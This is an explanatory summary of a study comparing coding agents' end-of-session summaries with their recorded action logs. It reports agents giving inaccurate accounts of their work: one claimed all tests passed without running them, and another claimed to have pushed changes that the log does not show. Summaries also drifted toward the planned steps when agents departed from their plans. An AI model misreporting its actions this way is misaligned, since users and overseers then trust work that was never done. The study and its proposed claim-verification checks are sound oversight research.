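Because the full log is long, many users rely on the summary an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with the 355,942 recorded actions. A typical session contained 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Another language model, given only the summary, could reconstruct little of what kinds of action the agent had taken, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

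A summary that listed all 59 actions would be no easier to read than the log, so leaving most of them out isn't a fault in itself. A more serious concern is that the amount left out gave users almost no warning of trouble. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether summaries drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the summary to sequences of action types and measured how much of the summary matched each of the other two, in order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but only reads and edits. Its summary then mentions the edit and the test:

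match with plan = 2/2,  match with log = 1/2,  difference = +0.5.

A positive difference means the summary resembles the plan more than it resembles the actions. The median across all sessions was zero, so summaries had no general tendency to follow the plan. But the difference rose as agents departed further from their plans, and it was mostly positive in the sessions where they departed most.

Some of this pattern follows from how the difference is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything in the summary that matches the plan must match the log at least as well, so the difference can't be positive. The result for large departures is more informative because the difference could have been positive or negative. The measure is crude, though, because each summary contains only about four claims.

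One agent wrote in its summary that all tests had passed, but it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another summary, an agent claimed to have sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. A person checked 99 claims that simple rules had been unable to match to the logs, and found no supporting action for 63 of them. Because the sample left out claims that the rules could match, it can't be used to estimate how often summaries are wrong. A language model doing the same comparison accepted many more of the claims, so using a second model to check the first may give false reassurance.

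Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. For the claim "all tests pass", a program could search the log for a test run and show the result beside the claim. If there was no test run, the user would see that while reading the summary, without having to suspect a problem first.
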